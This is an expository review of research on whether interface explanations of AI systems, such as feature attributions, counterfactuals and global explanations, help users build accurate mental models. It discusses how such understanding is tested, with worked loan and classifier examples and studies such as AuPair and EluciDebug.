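# Do Explanations Help Users Form Accurate Mental Models of AI Systems?

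## Mental models, explanations and the claim that one improves the other

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) that MYCIN, a medical AI program of the 1970s, already had a significant explanation component. The term XAI came much later, from a project at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

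Much of this research assumes that if developers build more transparent systems, users will be better able to understand them and will therefore trust them. Miller (2018) calls this the field's running hypothesis in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. In this literature, understanding a system usually means having an accurate mental model of it.

### Functional and structural mental models

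A mental model of a system is a user's beliefs about how the system works, what it will do and when it will fail. The model is accurate to the extent that those beliefs match how the system actually works and behaves. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. People build these models from experience and apply them to new objects. *Mental Models*, a chapter in Google PAIR's guidebook for designers of AI products, gives the example of someone who can steer a bicycle and so already knows something about steering a motorcycle.

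*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes functional mental models from structural ones. A functional model covers how to use a thing. For example, a novice may believe only that a computer displays whatever she types and keeps it once she presses "save". From this she can correctly predict that she will lose her work if she switches the computer off before saving.

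A structural model covers how and why a system works. For example, the dial on an ordinary household thermostat sets the temperature at which the heating switches off, and has no effect on how fast the room warms. People who know this set the dial to the temperature they want and wait. Many others turn it all the way up in a cold room to heat it faster, a classic confusion described in Essence of Software's *Conceptual models*.

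Functional models are good enough for everyday use, and structural models are useful when something breaks. According to UC Irvine's course notes, *Mental models*, structural models are also difficult to acquire from use alone. If people rarely learn how a system works by using it, perhaps explanations in the interface could help them learn.

Researchers use the term "mental model" in different ways. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that some evaluate what people believe about one particular system, while others collect lay theories about AI in general. Many of the beliefs were analogies or pictured the AI as a kind of person, and these fit neither the functional nor the structural type. An explanation in an interface is mostly relevant to beliefs about one particular system.

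### Why AI systems are harder to model than ordinary devices

An AI system may change by next month, unlike a hammer, which, as Google PAIR puts it, will be the same tomorrow as it is today. The system also derives its rules from data instead of having developers write them by hand. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) point out in *Tell Me More?* that the behaviour of a personalised system, such as a music recommender, becomes fully specified only after the system has learned from the individual user. No manual written in advance could describe that behaviour completely, and sometimes even the developers do not know precisely how the system works.

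The rules an AI system learns may not resemble how a person would do the task. Someone who sorts email by reading it will tend to assume that an automatic sorter also goes by the meaning of the message, when it may rely partly on length or the time of day, so its failures are surprising. Google PAIR describes a photo tool that finds every picture of a friend except some that show her from behind. Most people would recognise her in those pictures, so the user has no reason to expect the tool to miss them.

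Accurate mental models are harder to form for systems that generate text and code, because the same request can produce different outputs. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* describes the abilities of such systems as "jagged", superhuman on some tasks and brittle on others, with boundaries that move as developers update the models. Wrong beliefs about these systems can cause harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, mention programmers who set their version-control software to ignore sensitive files. A programmer who believes that an AI coding agent cannot read those files may unknowingly send them to an outside company.

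### Kinds of explanation, in one refused loan

Suppose a bank's model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from two inputs, income and existing debt. The average estimate is 90%, and the bank lends at 75% or above. One applicant gets 65%, and the bank refuses her. (The figures are invented.)

A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. SHAP, a popular method, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It starts from the average estimate, adds the applicant's details one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change that each detail makes. Suppose the average is 90, and the estimate drops to 80 with her income alone, 85 with her debt alone, and 65 with both. Income lowers the estimate by 10 points when it is added first and by 20 when it is added second, so its score is −15. Debt lowers it by 5 or 15, so its score is −10. Together,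 the two scores account for the 25-point difference between her estimate and the average.

A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the input that would change the output. For example, the bank would have approved her if she had earned $200 more a month. This is close to how people ask for reasons. Miller, who surveyed the social science of explanation, stresses that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, not just why it happened. The attribution scores do not answer that question, because a score of −15 for income does not show how much more income she would have needed.

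An example-based explanation shows similar cases that the system has seen or classified. The applicant might see three earlier applicants who had similar income and debt and were refused. She has to work out which similarities mattered.

All of these are local explanations, because they concern one output. A global explanation describes the whole system: the model uses only income and debt, low income counts for more when debt is high, and the bank lends at 75%. *Guideline 11* of Microsoft's advice to designers suggests mixing local and global explanations as needed.

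### From explanation to use

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) state the usual theory as a hypothesis: good, satisfying explanations let users develop a good mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and good performance. This depends on several unstated steps, any of which can fail. The explanation must describe the system accurately, and users must pay attention to it, read it correctly, generalise from it to new cases and use what they have learned in their work.

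Explanations are not guaranteed to be truthful. In many current methods, as Martens and colleagues point out, a second algorithm produces the explanation after the model has made its decision, so the explanation can be inconsistent with the model. If the refusal letter cites unstable employment but the model ignores employment, the explanation is false. SHAP software usually approximates its scores, so two runs on the same case with different random seeds can rank different features first.

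Kulesza and colleagues distinguish an explanation's soundness, meaning how truthfully it describes the system, from its completeness, meaning how much of the system it describes. Replacing a model's weighted sum with a few simple rules makes an explanation less sound, while showing only part of the reasoning makes it less complete. An incomplete explanation can also mislead. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a woman a loan and gives her a counterfactual about her income, job tenure and loan amount, but doesn't tell her that the model would also have approved her had she been a man.

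Paying attention takes time, and people do it when they expect to benefit. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Bunt and colleagues in which users who had no direct control over a system's reasoning showed very little interest in any type of explanation. A loan officer with forty files to clear may skip an explanation that a refused applicant would have good reason to read.

Users can misread explanations in several ways. Martens and colleagues describe a hypothetical credit officer who receives SHAP scores for 20 features, does not know what the scores mean, and is convinced that only income matters. The officer therefore ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. Their hypothetical judge makes a worse mistake, rejecting a plea agreement because the explanation lists a criminal record and unstable employment, even though the model predicted a low risk of reoffending.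 A subtler error is to mistake a statement about the model for a statement about the world. An explanation of why the system refused a loan may not explain why the applicant is a poor risk, because the model can rely on a feature that predicts default without causing it.

Users can understand an explanation of one decision and still generalise wrongly from it. The extra $200 decides the outcome for this applicant, but an officer who concludes that $200 usually makes the difference will be wrong about someone with twice her debt. Users' existing beliefs can also stop them from learning how a system works. Tullio and colleagues studied a system that predicted whether office workers were free to talk, and found that users often fitted contradictory evidence into the mental model they already had. Researchers usually check whether users have generalised correctly with simulation tests, in which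 people predict a system's outputs.

Accurate beliefs about a model improve decisions only if they change what the user does. An officer may know exactly where the model errs but lack the authority to overrule it or the document needed to settle the case. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for DARPA's programme, therefore want evaluators to test how well the person and the machine work together, as well as how each performs.

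As a rough calculation, if each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The steps are surely not independent, since a user who attends closely probably reads better too, but it would still be rash to assume that the last step succeeds because the first one does.

### Understanding, trust, reliance and performance

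Studies measure success at different points along this chain and often draw conclusions about points they did not measure. The table separates the outcomes that are most often confused.

| Outcome | What it is | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the mental model | Match between the user's beliefs and the system | Predicting the system's outputs, or which inputs matter |
| Perceived understanding | How well users say they understand | Self-ratings |
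| Satisfaction | Whether users find the explanation adequate and useful | Questionnaires |
| Trust | Willingness to depend on the system | Questionnaires |
| Reliance | How far users actually follow the outputs | Rate of agreement with the system |
| Decision accuracy | How often the user, with the system's help, decides correctly | Share of correct decisions |

A user's mental model can become more accurate while their trust in the system falls. A loan officer who learns that the bank's model takes no account of recent job losses has a more accurate mental model, and ought to trust the model less for applicants who have just lost their jobs. A study that measured success by trust would record this as a failure. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that explanations should raise trust only where trust is justified. Decision accuracy, by contrast, can overstate understanding.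 If the model is better than the officer, an officer who follows it blindly will make better decisions without understanding the model any better.

Satisfaction is a particularly weak proxy for understanding. Hoffman and colleagues define it as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. When they tested their satisfaction questionnaire, eight volunteers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of topics such as cruise control, and the good ones averaged 42.75 points against 30.00. This is some evidence that satisfaction tracks quality, but the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as errors, so the result does not show that people can spot a fluent explanation that is false.

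*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveys 97 papers with user studies and provides the broadest evidence on how these outcomes relate. Explanations tended to raise perceived understanding, but their effect on tested understanding was mixed. About half of the papers that compared explanations with no explanation or a random one found an increase in trust. Self-reports and behaviour were often only weakly related, and in one case users said they trusted a model but did not follow its suggestions. The survey also describes work by Chromik and colleagues, who found that people's ratings of their own understanding consistently fell after they were asked to apply it. Psychologists call this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

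A study that compares explanation methods only with each other can show which works best, but not whether that method works better than no explanation. The no-explanation baseline matters because users also learn from simply using a system.

### The case for explanations in the interface, and the main doubt

Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust* argues for explanations on the grounds that users with clear mental models of a system's capabilities and limits can tell when to rely on a prediction and when to use their own judgement. Its examples are simple and rather persuasive. A running app that has no street-light data should make that clear to someone planning a route after 6 p.m., because the runner can then supply the missing knowledge. A restaurant app that recommends only Italian food looks broken until the user learns that it searches only within one block and she is in Little Italy.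 Each explanation helps the user predict where the output will be poor by giving her one fact, without describing the algorithm.

Kelley and Woodruff, in *Advancing Explainability Through AI Literacy and Design Resources*, want users to have such information throughout their experience with a product. In their fictional case, a navigation app suspends a woman's most profitable route over safety concerns, and she has to investigate the decision before she can contest it. Kulesza and colleagues argue in their 2012 study that when a personalised system goes wrong because of what it has learned in use, only the user can correct it, and she needs some idea of how it works to do so.

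Sanchez and colleagues cite research going back to 1984 which found that understanding a system's inner mechanisms can improve learning, retention and performance. This is evidence that an accurate mental model helps people use a system well. It doesn't show whether an explanation in the interface, such as a sentence or a chart, gives users an accurate mental model, and the case for such explanations depends on that.

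The main reason for doubt is that an explanation may raise users' confidence without improving their knowledge. Microsoft recommends explanations but warns in the same guideline that their mere presence increases trust and may lead people to rely on a system even when it could be wrong. Martens and colleagues describe an illusion of understanding that hindsight makes worse, because users who have read the explanation wrongly assume they could have predicted the output. The danger is greatest when a wrong output comes with a tidy explanation. Suppose a clerk had mistyped the refused applicant's income. The officer would still see −15 for income and −10 for debt. Those figures would be faithful to what the model did with the wrong number, so the officer would have to check the payslip to find the mistake.

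## How researchers test whether a user's mental model is accurate

Researchers cannot directly observe whether an explanation has made a user's mental model more accurate, so they have to draw out the user's beliefs. Sanchez and colleagues list the usual methods, including interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension questions, prediction tests and drawing. Each method rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes the results hard to compare. According to *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, the choice of method depends more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on theory.

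### Forward simulation

In a forward simulation test, participants see an input, sometimes with an explanation, and predict the system's output. For example, a loan officer might read a new application and predict whether the bank's model will approve it. Her answer counts as right if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of an image classifier on pictures of birds, scored participants' predictions of the classifier's output separately from their answers about the bird's species. A participant can recognise the species without foreseeing that the classifier will get it wrong, or the reverse.

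Asking users to predict a system's outputs is the most direct test of a functional mental model, since they need to know what the system does but not why. But the scores also depend on things other than understanding. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had participants study 16 examples and then make predictions without looking back at them. Some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned, so a low score may partly reflect poor memory.

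### Loss in Value: partial credit for near misses

Scoring predictions as right or wrong works badly when a system has many possible outputs. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) had 86 people predict the next move of an agent playing on a board of 36 squares, where a blind guess on an empty board has a 1 in 36 chance of being right. In tests like this, almost everyone predicts the obvious moves correctly and misses the others, so researchers comparing two explanations may miss a real difference between them.

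Their remedy, Loss in Value, uses the agent's own estimate of how good each move is:

Loss in Value = agent's value for the move it chose − agent's value for the move the participant predicted

Suppose the agent values its chosen move at 0.60, a second move at 0.58 and a third at 0.10 (invented figures). Someone who predicts the second move is off by 0.02, and someone who predicts the third is off by 0.50. If predictions are scored only as right or wrong, both errors count the same.

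Hamid, Dodge and colleagues used the absolute size of this loss in *Loss in Value*, a study of 69 people with no background in AI. Participants watched three games of an expanded tic-tac-toe and made 17 predictions. Thirty-four saw the original explanations, and 35 saw a version the designers had revised to suit a wider range of users. The groups differed on one prediction under right-or-wrong scoring and on six under Loss in Value.

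Participants' comments suggested that the cause was the revised version's list of the agent's top five options, which came from its previous turn. The list was a good guide for three of the six predictions, but before the other three, the latest move had changed the course of the game. On those three, people who had the list picked outdated moves from it significantly more often than people who had never seen it.

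To see whom the explanations served, the researchers also compared participants who had at least three of five traits with everyone else. The traits were: caution about unfamiliar technology, low confidence in using it, interest in it mainly as a means to finish a task, a habit of gathering all the information first, and a preference for learning step by step. The two versions gave different results on all six predictions for participants with these traits and on four for everyone else. Right-or-wrong scoring missed half of the differences in each group. The revision helped both groups on one move, hurt both on another, and hurt only the group with these traits on a third. Women's predictions were closer to correct than men's with both versions, which right-or-wrong scoring also failed to show.

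These subgroup findings are leads to follow up. The researchers describe the differences on the six predictions as "visibly noticeable", but dividing 69 people in several ways across 17 predictions will produce some differences by chance. Loss in Value also works only for systems that put a value on every option. If the agent plays well, a strong player who knows nothing about the agent will still predict good moves and get a low loss.

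### Counterfactual simulation

In this test, participants see an input and the system's output for it, usually with an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of the input. The officer might see the refused applicant again with half the debt. Her prediction shows whether she knows which details affect the model's output and in which direction. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants make the edit themselves, changing one attribute to get a different output. Hase and Bansal supplied the edits because that is easier to do on a large scale. Researchers also use the method on language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human and AI judges read a question and a model's answer, then predict the model's answer to an altered question.

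The test uses only edited versions of one case, so a good score does not show that someone can predict the system's output on very different cases. Participants can also score well by repeating the original output if most edits leave it unchanged, so Hase and Bansal chose edits that were equally likely to change the output or leave it the same.

A harder problem is that computer-generated edits can be nonsense. One altered film review in Hase and Bansal's study read "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". They defend including such items because the model will still respond to them in some way, and they wanted to cover all of its behaviour. That is a fair aim for someone testing a model, but it matters less for users who will never see such a sentence.

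### Comprehension questions

Kulesza and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in their 2012 study of a music recommender. Each of six questions described a goal, such as getting a radio station to play more artists similar to the Beatles, and offered four possible actions. Participants chose the best one and stated how many options they had been able to rule out, which gave a confidence value from 1 to 4. (The definition is slightly odd, since a person who rules out all four has nothing left to choose.) A right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1:

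score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

The score runs from −24 (always wrong and fully confident) to +24 (always right and fully confident). A participant who gives four right answers at confidence 3 and two wrong answers at confidence 4 scores 12 − 8 = 4, close to the middle of the scale, although two thirds of her answers were right. Depending on confidence, four right answers out of six can produce any score from −4 to 14. Someone who guesses at random with confidence 1 will average −3, not zero.

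Weighting answers by confidence makes sense because people are more likely to act on a mistake they are sure of. But the score then reflects both knowledge and confidence, so one group could outscore another partly because its members are more confident. To check for this, Kulesza and colleagues repeated their comparison without the confidence values and got a nearly identical result.

Comprehension questions also cover only what the researcher thought to ask. The six questions here were about ways to steer the station, which suited a study of people correcting a recommender. But the researchers wrote one group's tutorial by going through each action a user could take and describing how the recommender would respond. The tutorial and the test therefore probably covered much of the same material, and the scores may overstate how well people would handle situations outside it.

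### Stating the rule in words

Researchers can also ask participants to describe how they think the system works, and compare the descriptions with how it actually works. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined this method with forward simulation in a study of 200 people. Participants saw line graphs with a highlighted region and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. The AI labelled a graph A if it had a peak at the key place and B if it had a valley there. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders sorted the descriptions into correct, incorrect and none, and agreed on 173 of the 200 before they discussed the rest.

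The two tests often gave different results. Among participants who saw fully accurate explanations, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test items correctly. Only 12 of them named the right rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned a rule they couldn't put into words, just as fluent speakers often can't state the grammar they use. Others may have learned to use the highlighting without understanding what the AI did. Baer and colleagues could not tell these cases apart. Their coding could also be too generous, since a brief mention of "peaks" might count as correct.

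Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, found a similar split in the tic-tac-toe experiment. The revised explanations raised participants' scores for describing how the agent worked but appear to have made participants worse at predicting its moves. With only one of these tests, the researchers would have seen either the improvement or the apparent decline, but not both.

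### Predicting errors

Knowing where a system fails is the most useful part of a mental model for someone deciding whether to rely on that system. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) links simulation tests to the broader goal of understanding when a system is likely to be correct. Researchers can test this understanding more directly by showing participants a case and asking whether the system will get it right.

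Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, used a classifier well suited to testing users' mental models. It labels a sentence positive or negative by adding up scores for its words, but it mishandles contractions. For example, it labels "I do not like it!" negative but "Wasn't good..." positive. A user who has noticed this pattern can predict similar mistakes.

The timing of a question affects what it measures. Hamid and colleagues asked participants after each move whether the agent's reasoning had a flaw. Anyone who knows the game can spot a bad move once it has been played, so a good answer may show knowledge of the game rather than of the agent. Overall accuracy scores also mislead. If a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a participant who always predicts that it will be right scores 90% but catches none of the ten errors. Researchers should therefore report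 the share of errors that participants caught separately from the share of correct outputs that they doubted.

### Self-report and the perceived predictability scale

The easiest method is to ask people how well they understand the system. Of the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues surveyed, 22 measured understanding this way and 25 used some kind of test. Only nine did both, so 13 relied on self-report alone.

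Many such questionnaires are improvised. Schuff and colleagues developed theirs more carefully, to measure how predictable a system seems to its users. They began with 60 candidate statements and cut them to six using expert ratings, interviews and a trial with 200 people. Users rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score is the average. Two statements concern predictability overall, two whether the user has seen enough of the system's behaviour, and two whether that behaviour has consistent reasons (for example, "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior").

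In the trial, people rated an invented classifier of coloured shapes. The six ratings agreed closely with one another, and average scores differed between more and less predictable versions of the classifier. These results are good evidence that the scale consistently measures one thing related to predictability. They don't show that a person with a high score can predict the system, because all six of that person's answers could be mistaken in the same way.

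A second study with 200 people tested this using the mood classifier. Participants saw 20 examples, predicted the output for new sentences and then filled in the scale. Their ratings had almost no correlation with their success (0.05). Participants who saw a heatmap of the important words rated the classifier as more predictable than those who saw the same information as a bar chart, but the format had no detectable effect on their predictions. Random noise in the classifier made participants' predictions worse without lowering their ratings. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people fell back on their own reading of each sentence, which they couldn't do with abstract shapes.

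They also report that higher ratings went with moderately better predictions in a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for trust and other factors. But the raw correlation was only 0.05, which is too weak for the scale to replace a test. Other ratings have been little better at predicting accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predicted their accuracy, and in Baer and colleagues' study the correlations averaged 0.24 at most. Self-report is still worth collecting, because a loan officer who feels sure of the model may stop checking it whether or not she is right.

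### Three faults that inflate results

An explanation shown during a test can give away the answer. LIME, a feature attribution method that Hase and Bansal tested, displays the model's predicted probability along with its scores, so a participant who sees this next to a test item can read off the output. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that tested people on the same items that had been explained to them. In their own forward test, they explained one set of examples and tested people on another. Explanations can stay on screen if they do not reveal the output. Baer and colleagues' highlighting showed participants where to look on a curve, but participants still had to see whether it had a peak or a valley there.

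In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show a subtler form of this fault in tests that use language models in place of human participants to save money. To stop the models from solving the task themselves, researchers sometimes replace class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label. It scored higher than every real method in the comparison, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

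In some tasks, participants can predict a system's outputs by giving the correct answer, without understanding the system. If a classifier labels 90% of film reviews correctly, a participant who judges the reviews well but knows nothing about the classifier will predict about 90% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so that someone who always gave the correct answer would score only 50%.

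Balancing the items only partly solves the problem. On balanced items, Poché and colleagues' stand-ins scored above 70% on several datasets, given only a description of the task and the class names. To reach 70%, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7), presumably because the same cases were hard for both. People may also misread the same ironic review that a classifier gets wrong. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by using meaningless curves, but the resulting task doesn't resemble anyone's job.

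A study needs a baseline without explanations because people also learn from plain examples. In 2020, Hase and Bansal knew of no earlier forward simulation study with such a baseline. They tested each person twice. Participants first studied plain examples and predicted the model's outputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same items again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, which seems too strong. Seeing the examples and answering the questions a second time could also help, and only a group that repeated both rounds without explanations would show by how much. Baer and colleagues gave every group some kind of explanation. People with inaccurate explanations scored close to chance, but without a baseline the study could not show whether those explanations had misled them or had just been useless.

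## Interfaces that explain how the whole system works

A loan officer who knew how the bank's whole model worked could predict its output for any applicant without needing a separate explanation of each decision. An interface that taught her this would have to present it well. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, a systematic review, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) point out that developers often treat presentation as secondary to the algorithm that produces the explanation. But a more basic question is whether ordinary users can learn how an AI system works at all, even from a good teacher.

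### What people can learn from a tutor

In their 2012 study, Kulesza and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair. Listeners started a station by naming an artist, then steered it by rating songs or setting guidelines, such as a preference for garage rock or a ban on songs from the 1980s. All 62 participants received a 15-minute tutorial on how to use the service, and 30 of them received another 15 minutes on how AuPair chose songs. Everyone learned, for example, that a station plays music by similar artists, but only these 30 learned that AuPair judged similarity from the words used to describe each artist, with more weight on distinctive words. A listener who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than "oldies".

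Participants then used AuPair as they pleased for five days. The group with the longer tutorial scored higher on the comprehension questions both right after the tutorial and on the last day, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. People therefore retained what the tutorial had taught them, but those who had the short tutorial did not learn the missing material by using the service. The short-tutorial group still became more confident. On the first day, they rated their certainty about how AuPair worked at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 in the other group. By the fifth day, the ratings were almost equal, at 5.25 and 5.3.

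The same researcher gave every tutorial from a script, with slides, demonstrations and practice, and AuPair itself did not explain its choices. The experiment is good evidence that people with no technical background can learn the basics of a recommender in 15 minutes from someone who has prepared the lesson, but it does not show whether an interface could teach them the same things. The longer tutorial also gave people twice as much instruction, and another 15 minutes on the controls might have helped them with questions about which control to use.

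Knowing more had modest practical benefits. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their playlists. People whose scores rose most over the five days did find the effort of adjusting their stations more worthwhile, but the rise in scores accounted for only 7% of the variation in those ratings. Better understanding may have made the adjustments more effective, or people may have learned by making adjustments. Kulesza and colleagues prefer the first explanation because, among people who had the short tutorial, those who adjusted their stations more did not learn more. But the same result would occur if people need some instruction before they can learn from their own adjustments.

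Confidence with computers in general rose for 22 of the 30 people in the longer tutorial and 16 of the 32 in the shorter one. The researchers found that 22 of 30 was significantly different from an even split. The more relevant test, a direct comparison of the two groups, falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p is about 0.06).

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on an AI writing assistant, with a video in place of the tutor. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model produced the assistant's suggestions and how the text already in the editor affected them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. The assistant offered up to five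 suggestions at a time, and the researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five.

People who watched the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors. They also tended to accept a larger share of the flawed suggestions. Rismani and colleagues had predicted the opposite and had seen it in a pilot with eight people, where flawed suggestions made up 11% of those accepted after the longer video and 22% after the shorter one. The researchers suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant trusted it too much.

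Another possible explanation is that more native English speakers saw the short video (16 of 24 people) than the long one (10 of 24). The researchers report that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082) and acknowledge it as a possible limitation. Even a non-significant imbalance can distort a result, and this one would plausibly affect how many grammar mistakes people notice.

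If the effect is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that understanding is harmful. The longer video covered how the assistant produced suggestions, but its list of topics does not mention mistakes. Viewers gained a more accurate model of the mechanism without learning when the output would be wrong. Language models also rarely misspell words, so viewers who had just learned that a language model wrote the suggestions had some reason to stop checking the spelling.

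### Soundness against completeness

A designer replacing the tutor with an interface has to decide how much to simplify. In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues studied whether it is worse to make an explanation less sound, by describing a simpler system than the real one, or less complete, by leaving parts out.

Their music recommender first found the 15 listeners, out of about 200,000, whose tastes were closest to the participant's, and picked 20 artists those listeners often played. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether a song is loud enough and then whether its tempo falls in a certain range. Each tree voted on whether the participant would like a song, and the share of votes gave the system's confidence.

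The researchers printed the explanations on paper. The soundest version showed a sample of the real trees. A less sound version showed one tree that approximated all 100, and the least sound showed a single test on a single feature, such as danceability. They varied completeness by changing how many of the 15 similar listeners a participant saw, and by including or leaving out the system's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process. They combined these into four versions: high in both soundness and completeness, medium in both, sound but incomplete, and complete but unsound.

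Seventeen people each listened to up to eight recommended songs and told a researcher after each one why they thought the system had chosen it. Their score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

People who used the version high in both soundness and completeness earned three of the four best scores, including the highest, 8.4. The researchers had expected the medium version to strike the best balance, but most people who used it scored near the bottom. People with the sound but incomplete version also did poorly, and one of them said at the end that she was still trying to understand the sheet about song choice. People with the complete but unsound version considered the explanations most worth their effort, but gave the three lowest trust ratings. One of them couldn't see why the sheets kept mentioning loudness and never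 energy. This was a fair objection because the sheets had reduced 100 trees to one test.

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, and that designers who have to simplify should give up soundness first. Seventeen people cannot support a rule like that. Each version had only four or five users. Even if the explanations made no difference, one version or another would take at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time. Every participant also received some explanation, so the study could not show that any version was better than none. (Baer and colleagues' controlled test of soundness, with 200 people, used explanations of single outputs.)

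The researchers describe the study as qualitative, and its observations of how people read the sheets are more useful than the ranking. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though one of the sheets listed every feature it did use. One woman who had already read that sheet several times asked whether the computer knew the lyrics, and had to read it again to conclude that it probably didn't. People can easily mistake a full list for a set of examples, so designers should say when a list is complete.

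People also talked far more about features than about the process that combined them, and some named a single feature as the whole reason for a recommendation. The flow chart helped most with this, since half of those who referred to it described the process correctly, but few people looked at it often. Most of the participants' time went to the sheet about the current song, the only one that changed as they listened.

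### EluciDebug: an explanation that users can edit

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, applied these lessons in EluciDebug, a working program that looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. It shows users why it sorted each message, and users correct it by editing the explanation.

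The researchers chose a naive Bayes classifier, which is simple enough to explain almost in full. It treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. For each topic, it estimates how likely a word is to appear:

Pr(word | topic) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word appears in the topic's training messages, and ΣF is the total number of words in those messages. The smoothing term p, normally 1, acts like an extra occurrence of the word, and Σp is the sum of p over all distinct words in the training messages. Without smoothing, a word that never appeared in a baseball training message would have zero probability under that topic, and one such word would rule out baseball regardless of the rest of the message.

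Suppose the training messages contain 50 distinct words, with 100 words of hockey text and 100 of baseball text. "Stanley" appears four times in the hockey text and never in the baseball text. Its probability is (1 + 4) / (50 + 100) = 5/150 for hockey and (1 + 0) / (50 + 100) = 1/150 for baseball, so the ratio is 5. EluciDebug displays the words of a message as a cloud, where each word is sized by this ratio and coloured by the topic where it is more probable. "Stanley" would be larger than a word with a ratio of 2. If "Stanley" appeared twice in the message, the ratio would be 5 × 5 = 25.

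The classifier also considers the number of messages in each folder. If both folders hold the same number, a message in which "Stanley" is the only known word has odds of 5 to 1 in favour of hockey, or a probability of 83%. If the baseball folder holds five times as many messages and the word probabilities stay the same, the two effects cancel out and the probability falls to 50%. EluciDebug shows the folder sizes as a bar chart under the word cloud.

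In another panel, each word has a bar for each topic, and users can drag a bar up or down to change the smoothing term, p. If a user raises the hockey bar for "Stanley" so that p goes from 1 to 6, the word's probability in hockey becomes (6 + 4) / (55 + 100) = 10/155, and the ratio rises from 5 to about 9.7. The classifier now behaves as if it had seen the word five more times in hockey messages.

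An edit like this would have less effect as the program learned from more messages. With ten times as much hockey text and 40 sightings of "Stanley", five extra sightings would raise the word's probability by only about 12%, whereas the original edit nearly doubled it. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing the smoothing terms in step with the counts. Here, p becomes 60 and Σp becomes 550, so the probability is (60 + 40) / (550 + 1,000), the same as just after the user's edit.

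The researchers tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, in which they could only move messages into the right folder. The program started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. Participants had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible.

By the end, users of the full program had trained classifiers with an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the control group. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of messages put in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the classifier finds. Users of the full program had sorted an average of 47 messages by hand, compared with 182 for the control group, and had mostly added, removed and adjusted words instead.

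These scores come from classifiers that used a short list of words, ten by default. The researchers later recalculated the results using every word in the messages that people had sorted, which is common practice for text classifiers. The control group then scored higher, 0.94 against 0.87. Explanation and editing therefore helped most when the classifier was limited to a few words or had few examples. Someone willing to sort 180 messages would have gotten better results from an ordinary classifier that used every word, without explanations.

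People who used the full program scored 52% higher on the test of their mental models. Participants saw three short training messages about swimming and tennis, then explained how the program would classify 12 new ones. The researchers marked only the reasons given, so lucky guesses earned no points.

| What decided the classification | Maximum score | Full program | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
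| Words with an obvious link to the topic | 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Words with no obvious link | 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Number of messages in each folder | 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
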